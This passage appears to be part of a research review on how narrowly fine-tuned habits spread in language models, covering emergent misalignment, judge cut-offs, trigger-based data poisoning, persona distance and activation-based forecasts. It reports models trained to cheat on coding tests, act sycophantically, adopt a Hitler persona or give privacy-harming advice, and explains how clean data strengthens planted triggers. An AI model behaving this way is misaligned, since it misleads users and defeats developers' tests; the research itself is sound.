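| Each of the seven other questions | 17% | 26% |
| Average of all eight | 22% | 25% |

A researcher who used only the wish question would conclude that more insecure code makes the model safer. The average across questions shows the correct overall trend but obscures the one question where the habit is strongest with less training data.

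Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three doses to check that the falling curves weren't noise, and the intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. That is fairly good evidence, but bootstrapped intervals from six runs are about 30% too narrow if the bootstrap resamples the runs, and the researchers picked out the peaks after seeing the curves. A new set of runs at the same doses would settle whether the curves for particular questions turn downwards.

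Averaging also makes a habit look weaker when only a few questions bring it out. After the 10,000 ordinary conversations, GPT-4o's remaining misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions. If they account for all of it, the average rate on those two is about 1.6%, four times the overall rate. A developer who accepts anything below 1% would then pass the model based on the overall rate, even though its average on those two questions is above the limit.

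### Where the judge draws the line

A cut-off on a judge's scores can hide a real shift. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 (fine) to 100 (worst possible), and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. Training raises the mean from 20 to 65 inside the training context and from 20 to 35 outside it.

| Invented scores | Before training | After, inside | After, outside | Transfer ratio |
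|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share scoring 70 or more | 0.04% | 37% | 1% | 0.03 |
| Share scoring 50 or more | 2% | 84% | 16% | 0.17 |
| Mean score | 20 | 65 | 35 | 0.33 |

The answers are the same in every row. With a cut-off of 70, the habit looks almost perfectly narrow. The mean score shows that a third of the shift carried over, mostly in answers that got worse but didn't cross the cut-off. Missing these changes matters more outside the training context, where shifts are usually smaller.

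Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested how much their results depended on the cut-off. They had fine-tuned four small models on advice that is sensible in its original context, then asked the models about situations where the same advice would be wrong. For example, the training data recommend keeping the raw recordings from a wildlife survey. A fine-tuned Llama model also recommended keeping recordings from people's homes, partly because background noise can reveal when someone is home.

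They counted a score of 70 or more as misaligned. On the privacy questions, misalignment was at most 2.4% before training and between 11.9% and 31.2% afterwards. They repeated the comparison with cut-offs from 50 to 90, and although the rates changed, the pattern before and after training held for all four models on all three subjects. This is good evidence that the harm is real, but it doesn't tell us how large the effect is, because that depends on the cut-off.

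Bakman and colleagues ran this check only on the questions where they expected the advice to go wrong. They conclude that the misalignment is narrow because the other questions showed little of it, but that conclusion still depends on the cut-off of 70. Repeating the check on the other questions, or publishing their mean scores, would show whether the cut-off missed milder shifts.

Rules about which answers to score can have a similar effect. Models trained on insecure code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, which Wang and colleagues don't classify as misaligned. They suggest this is one reason insecure code seemed to cause less misalignment than bad advice. But a Python script in answer to a question about boredom is still a clear sign that the training has spread.

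### Clean results from tests without cues

The models trained on sensible advice did well on general safety tests. One Llama model, trained on data about choosing animals by sex for breeding, gave misaligned answers to 51.1% of questions about equality between men and women. Its rate was 1.8% on the eight standard questions used to test for emergent misalignment, which had nothing to do with choosing between males and females.

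A cue can be more than a shared word. Bakman and colleagues rewrote the privacy questions to avoid the 20 words that most strongly brought out the trained answers. Misalignment fell but remained well above its level before training. Researchers who want a test without cues may therefore have to change a question's structure as well as its vocabulary.

The amount of corrective data mattered less than its subject. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples didn't reliably reduce the privacy problem. Adding 50 good answers about privacy returned the problem to its original rate. It's encouraging that so few were enough, but a developer has to know that privacy is the problem before writing them.

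Researchers can't always guess the cue from the training data. Some developers use inoculation prompts, instructions added during training to explain a strange behaviour so that the model won't show it without them. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the answers about Hitler with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt. With the original instruction, they nearly always did. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which a researcher would probably have included as a safe comparison, also brought the behaviour back at a substantial rate.

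### When earlier training changes the spread

Dose usually refers to the fine-tuning data, but what a model learned before fine-tuning can also affect how far a behaviour spreads. Askin and colleagues tested this by training a small model from scratch on artificial token sequences. Each task had two valid ways of answering, such as giving the first or the last step of a sequence. They arbitrarily labelled one way "misaligned", trained the model to use the other everywhere, and then fine-tuned it to use the "misaligned" one in a single domain.

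The researchers varied the share of the original training data that used the "misaligned" answer from 32.5% to 100%. As this share increased, the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers in other domains rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task. As a percentage of the rate in the fine-tuned domain, it rose from 20% to 37%.

The ratio helps to explain the increase. Dividing each outside rate by its ratio gives the rate in the fine-tuned domain:

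7 / 0.20 = 35%  
15 / 0.37 ≈ 41%.

If the ratio had stayed at 20%, the outside rate would have risen only to about 8%, so most of the increase to 15% came from wider spread rather than from the model learning the behaviour better where it was trained. On the easiest task, the outside rate stayed between 15% and 18% throughout.

Neither way of answering was harmful, so this result may apply as much to arbitrary preferences as to misalignment. If it holds for language models, a liking for spreadsheets might spread further in a model already trained on many texts by people who like them. But the experiment used a tiny model and meaningless sequences, and real preferences have associations that these artificial answers lack.

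### Doses of a harmless preference

Adding ordinary data can strengthen a harmless habit. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers try to train a model to answer in German using lists of numbers that contain a trigger. The model never answers in German when trained only on these lists, but it does when the researchers add similar lists without the trigger or the habit. For a dataset of fixed size, the effect is strongest when an intermediate share of the lists carries the habit and nearly absent when all or none do.

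The study explains this with a simple regression, and a stripped-down version shows the idea. Suppose the model can attribute the habit to the task (writing lists of numbers) or to the trigger, and the task is the stronger signal by a factor of 3. If every example has both, then

3 × w_task + w_trigger = 1,

where the weights w are what the model learns. Training tends to favour small weights, and the smallest ones that fit are w_task = 0.3 and w_trigger = 0.1. The task then accounts for 90% of the habit and the trigger for 10%, so the trigger has little effect in an ordinary conversation. Clean lists add the condition 3 × w_task = 0. Now the trigger has to account for everything, and it works outside the task as well.

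When the number of planted examples is fixed, adding clean ones lowers the planted examples' share of the data but strengthens the effect. Adding unrelated general instructions instead weakens the habit without removing it completely. A study that reports only that planted examples were 10% of the data therefore omits important information about what the other 90% contained.

Nobody has published curves like these for a preference such as the liking for spreadsheets. All 4,000 stories in each of the "likes" and "dislikes" sets conveyed an attitude, so the experiment didn't test smaller proportions. It's unclear whether 100 such stories among thousands of neutral ones would be enough to instill the preference. *Story Imprinting* reports mixed results from diluting its other datasets. Some simple triggered habits persisted when the data was mixed with ordinary chat, but traits transferred much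 less to a base model (one without assistant training) when the mix resembled the text used in early training.

The cues are untested too. In the spreadsheet training data, a user asks for a story and the model writes one, so a cue-matched test might present the choice between tasks as a scene in a story. As with any change of setting, researchers would need measurements before and after training for both kinds of prompt:

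cue effect = (after − before, with the cue) − (after − before, without it).

If training raised the rate of choosing spreadsheets from 45% to 65% in the story scene and from 36% to 38% in a plain question (invented figures), the cue effect would be 18 points, the difference between the two increases. Testing only the plain question would suggest that training had almost no effect.

Low doses will be especially hard to study for harmless preferences, because the shifts may be smaller than the variation between training runs. If that variation is 6 points, a comparison of four planted models with four neutral ones has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a 5-point shift in choices would probably look like no effect.

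## Predicting spread from the model's internal activity

Every test so far needs a trained model and a good guess about which prompts to try. If researchers could predict where a preference would spread from the model's internal activity before training, they could focus their tests on those contexts, or reject a dataset without training on it.

When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. Researchers call these numbers activations. Real lists have thousands of entries, and prompts that the model processes in similar ways tend to have lists that point in similar directions. Cosine distance measures how far the directions of two lists, a and b, differ:

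distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. Suppose the lists had only two entries and the average for a set of spreadsheet training prompts, called the centroid, was (4, 2).

| Test prompt (invented) | Activations | Cosine distance from centroid | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory sheet | (2, 1) | 0 | 2.2 |
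| Company accounts | (8, 4) | 0 | 4.5 |
| Logic puzzle | (1, 2) | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Letter of condolence | (−1, 2) | 1 | 5.0 |

The company accounts point in exactly the same direction as the training prompts, but they are further from those prompts in straight-line distance than the logic puzzle is.

A model has dozens of layers and there are several ways to measure distance, so someone who already knows how a model behaved after training can try every combination and report the one that fits best. A forecast made before training prevents this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true in general, but the case for it is strong when researchers have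 this many choices. Most of the studies below are only partly forecasts, because they use activations from before training but the researchers calculated the correlations after they had the results.

### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful habits spread mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. For test prompts, they took 2,000 from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept the 822 that a model with an "evil" system prompt had answered harmfully. They measured each prompt's cosine distance from the centroid of the training prompts, using the model's last-token activations before fine-tuning. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned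 models' answers from 0 (benign) to 100 (evil).

The further a prompt lay from the training data, the less harmful the answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over the 12 combinations. In the untrained models the correlation was −0.07, so the nearby prompts weren't just ones that get harmful answers from any model.

Individual prompts are harder to predict than −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each bin, which removes most of the variation between prompts. If R is the correlation between bin averages, and each score depends on distance in a straight line plus independent noise, the correlation r for single prompts follows from

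r² = R² / (R² + 20 × (1 − R²)).

For R = −0.73, r is about −0.23, so distance would explain only about 5% of the variation between single prompts. The researchers also reported the layer with the best correlation for each model. Many other layers gave similar results, so choosing the best one probably exaggerated the correlation but didn't create it.

Using more of the information in the activations gives better predictions for single prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a regression to predict a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from its activations before fine-tuning. The regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. But fitting it required scores from the fine-tuned model, so a developer couldn't use it to screen a dataset before fine-tuning on it.

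The scores are only moderately reliable. Li and colleagues rated 200 answers by hand, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the judge's. Two other judge models agreed with the first about as well as the hand ratings did. Random scoring errors would weaken the measured link with distance, so the true link could be stronger. A systematic error could strengthen the measured link, for example if the judge gave higher scores to long, free-ranging answers and those were more common near the training data.

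Distance also fails to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged. The gap between a question's most and least harmful versions averaged more than 50 points in all four models they report. In the three models where they compared predictors, distance had a correlation of −0.06 to −0.12 with harm across these versions. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts predicted harm better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

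### Open-ended prompts and changed formats

Prompts near the training data may draw more harmful answers because they are open-ended. A request for a poem leaves more room for harm than a request to translate a sentence, and Askin and colleagues had found that more open-ended prompts drew more harmful answers. When Li and colleagues had a model rate how open-ended the prompts were, the more open-ended ones lay much closer to the three advice datasets, which account for eight of the 12 combinations.

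A partial correlation would show how much of the link remains among equally open-ended prompts. In an invented case, distance has a correlation of −0.7 with harm and −0.8 with open-endedness, and open-endedness has a correlation of 0.7 with harm. The partial correlation is then

(−0.7 − (−0.8 × 0.7)) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.7²)) ≈ −0.33,

less than half the original figure. Insecure code provides better evidence for distance, because open-ended prompts weren't much closer to it. The four code-trained models still had an average correlation of −0.75 on the full set of 2,000 prompts.

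In three of the four datasets, people ask for advice, as they do in many of the test prompts, so Li and colleagues tested whether this shared format matters. They rewrote bad medical advice and Woodruff's unpopular tastes as code, and insecure code as advice. For example, a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos became the value returned by a function called "preferred_music_style". Changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, although the content was meant to stay the same. They conclude that advice spreads misalignment more effectively than code.

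However, rewriting advice as code changes more than its distance from the test prompts. In the original medical data, an assistant misleads a worried person who has asked for help, while in the code version a function returns a false rule about blood donation and nobody is obviously being misled. The code version may therefore suggest a less malicious assistant, which would also reduce the spread. Response length can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in response length.

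Bakman and colleagues found more direct evidence for the role of similarity. Before training, the model's activations on their questions about users' privacy were already much like its activations on the questions about research data. Training then shifted both sets of activations in similar directions, and adding the shift to a question's activations made the model give the misplaced advice.

### Distance from the default persona

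A model's persona is the character it presents, and its default persona is the one it presents without a system prompt, usually a helpful assistant. In their experiment on goblins and three other behaviours trained under 15 system prompts, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the untrained model from its default persona. They averaged the model's activations over 10,000 web texts under each system prompt and took the cosine distance between that average and the average without a system prompt.

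The further a training prompt was from the default, the narrower the resulting behaviour. The correlation between distance and narrowness score averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The later experiments all support this too, although the abstract says the opposite, that narrowness rises with similarity to the default. The four behaviours share the same 15 prompts and the same distances, so the 120 models provide much less evidence than 120 independent tests would. Zhao and colleagues also warn that distance only helps to rank training prompts by how narrow the behaviour will be, and doesn't predict how far it will spread.

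Researchers used activation patching to find which activations help produce a trained habit. They ran a fine-tuned model but replaced its activations at one layer, for chosen tokens only, with those from the model before fine-tuning. If the habit weakens, the replaced activations helped produce it. Narrow habits depended more on the system prompt tokens, and broad habits depended more on the short header that introduces the assistant's reply in every conversation. In the model trained to cheat on coding tests under "You are a helpful assistant", patching that header at a single layer cut cheating from 72% to 46%.

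A correlation can't show that distance itself makes a habit narrow, so Zhao and colleagues also trained models in two stages. Training the goblin habit without a system prompt moved the other prompts closer to the default, and habits trained later under those prompts spread more widely. The narrowness score for sycophancy fell from about 21 points to 7.4. When both stages trained the goblin habit, its score fell from 63.5 to 4.8, partly because the first stage had already spread the habit.

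| Goblin rate | Under the second-stage prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first stage of training made the second stage's effect spread further. When the second stage started from the first-stage model, it added 32.6 points under its own prompt and 21.6 under the others, a transfer ratio of about 0.66. Without the first stage, the ratio was close to zero.

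In another experiment, the first stage taught the model to respond to web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. This cut the prompt's distance from the default by 94%. When habits were trained afterwards, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins, the harmless habit. Sycophancy's narrowness also fell, to 16.9, in a control that left the distance almost unchanged, so some of its drop may come from extra training of any kind.

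The same idea can be used to keep a habit narrow. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers when it had no system prompt:

total loss = task loss + KL(original answers ‖ new answers),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ. Qwen3-4B's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. The penalty applied only without a system prompt but reduced goblins under many others, which is good evidence that these contexts share something that training can change.

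### Where the two accounts conflict

Li and colleagues compare different test prompts for one trained model, while Zhao and colleagues compare models trained in different contexts. Distance from the training data could explain both results. If most test contexts lie near the default persona, a training context far from that persona is also far from most of the tests, so we would expect the habit to spread little based on distance alone.

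The two teams disagree about whether personas are needed to explain spread. Zhao and colleagues think that training near the default changes a persona shared by all contexts. Li and colleagues reject the popular view that emergent misalignment is a switch to an evil persona. As evidence, they told non-fine-tuned models to be evil and measured the correlation between distance and harm. The average was near zero (−0.08), but it combines −0.66 for Olmo, about the same as for the fine-tuned Olmo, with +0.69 for Gemma. A persona that comes from an instruction may also behave differently from one that comes from training.

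*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models trained on different harmful data converge on the same internal representation of general misalignment. Li and colleagues found that the activation directions from different advice datasets were highly similar, but those from medical advice and insecure code had almost no similarity in Olmo. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the code model's direction from the medical model raised it to 15.3%. This is strong evidence against a single direction that works for every dataset.

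Li and colleagues found no shared direction for code, but this is weaker evidence against personas, because the role of personas may depend on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. Training small add-on matrices moved the model towards a misaligned-persona direction and produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while updating every parameter produced only 0.3%. They also transplanted such a direction into a related model, which then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Li and colleagues updated every parameter in all 12 of their models, which might explain their result.

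Distance from the training prompts also doesn't depend on the answers the model is trained on. It would be the same for good and bad replies to the same medical questions, so it can help predict where a habit will appear but not which habit the model learns. In one experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the training stories contain two characters with different habits, and the model picks up the habits of the character who is more like an AI assistant. Resemblance to the model's own persona can explain this result, but distance from the stories can't, because both characters appear in the same stories.

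An experiment could separate the accounts by varying the two distances independently. Researchers could choose two pairs of system prompts, one near the default and one far from it, with the same distance between the prompts in each pair. They would train the goblin preference under one prompt in each pair and test for it under the other. If only the distance between training and test matters, the preference should spread equally in both pairs. If a shared default persona also matters, it should spread more in the pair near the default.

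Zhao and colleagues' existing models could provide a first answer without new training. For training prompt s and test prompt t, a regression could estimate

rate under t = a + b × distance(s, t) + c × distance(s, default),

with the rate under the training prompt added as a control. A value of c near zero would favour Li and colleagues' account, and a clearly negative one would favour the shared persona. The same regression with a planted liking for spreadsheets would show whether the answer holds for harmless preferences.

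### Why some spread may be unavoidable

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that under certain conditions fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's outputs elsewhere. The simplest case is a model with two parameters, θ, whose output on an input x is θ · x. To raise the output on the training input (1, 0) by 1, gradient descent adds (1, 0) to θ. The output on the test input (0.6, 0.8) then rises by 0.6, while the output on (0, 1) doesn't change. The change spreads to (0.6, 0.8) because the output there also depends on the first parameter, which training had to move.

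For larger models, they define spillover as half the average squared change in output on the test inputs, and prove that

spillover ≥ c × (γ × ‖r₀‖ / (α × σ))².

Here r₀ is the error on the training examples before fine-tuning, σ is the greatest sensitivity of the model's outputs on those examples to its parameters, α is a scaling factor and c is a constant. The overlap γ measures how strongly the test outputs respond to the parameter changes that the training examples can cause, in the direction of change that affects those outputs least. If any of these directions has no effect on the test outputs, γ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

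The proof assumes squared error, but language models are usually trained on the log-probability of tokens. It also assumes that gradient descent fits the examples exactly, that the parameters change only a little, that the model responds smoothly to these changes, and that the training set is tiny compared with the number of parameters. The bound weakens as the number of examples grows, so it may guarantee very little for 4,000 stories. The researchers tested it only on small models, the most complex of which had a single attention layer. In that model, a penalty that kept the parameters close to their starting values didn't prevent spillover.

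They also found that spillover could grow as test inputs moved further from the training inputs. This does not contradict Li and colleagues' result, because the experiment made the input vectors longer without changing their typical directions, and cosine distance ignores length. The theorem covers any change in output, so a model that became slightly worse at French would count as having spillover even if its preference for spreadsheets had not spread beyond its training contexts.

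Training can also favour a broad solution even when a narrow one exists. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* shows that a model can learn to give bad advice in only one domain, but the researchers had to add a KL penalty to achieve this. The general solution reached a lower loss, was more robust to perturbations, and had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in early training. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, but none gave much better behaviour outside that domain for the same training loss.

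Nobody knows whether a general preference for analytical work is also easier to learn than a preference for spreadsheets alone. Researchers could test this directly by training the same model with and without a penalty on its other choices and comparing the losses.

### Forecasts for harmless preferences

The closest large test on harmless traits comes from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained four models separately on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models and measured the effect on 66 values in written dilemmas. To predict these effects, they compared each model's activations, before this training, for answers that supported a value with those for answers that opposed it. The similarity between two values on this measure had a rank correlation of 0.45 with how far training on one changed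 the other. For similarity between written descriptions of the values, the correlation was only 0.05, so similar descriptions are a poor basis for choosing held-out tests.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also tried to predict the size of a shift. They averaged the untrained model's activations over training data that seemed unrelated to a preference, then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered questions about its favourites. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B.

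| Named as favourite | Untrained | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The researchers tried different multiples and reported the best result, so these aren't blind forecasts. Even so, the method missed most of the rise for Reagan and predicted the wrong direction for New York. Training on ordinary data also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8%, so the fall came from fine-tuning itself. Compared with training on ordinary data, training on the planted data raised the preference by 2.6 points.

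So far, behaviour inside the training context may be a better guide than activations. Mukherjee and colleagues used the line fitted to four models to predict how far habits would spread in a fifth. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. However, this method can only predict spread after someone has trained the fifth model and measured the habit in its original topic.

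The six held-out pairs in the spreadsheet and Latin experiments would make a small, easy test of activation distance. Before training a model on the stories, researchers could rank the pairs by how far their activations lie from those of the stories, and publish the ranking. This would show, in particular, whether linguistics lies further from Latin than cryptography does, as Kimi's held-out choices would suggest.
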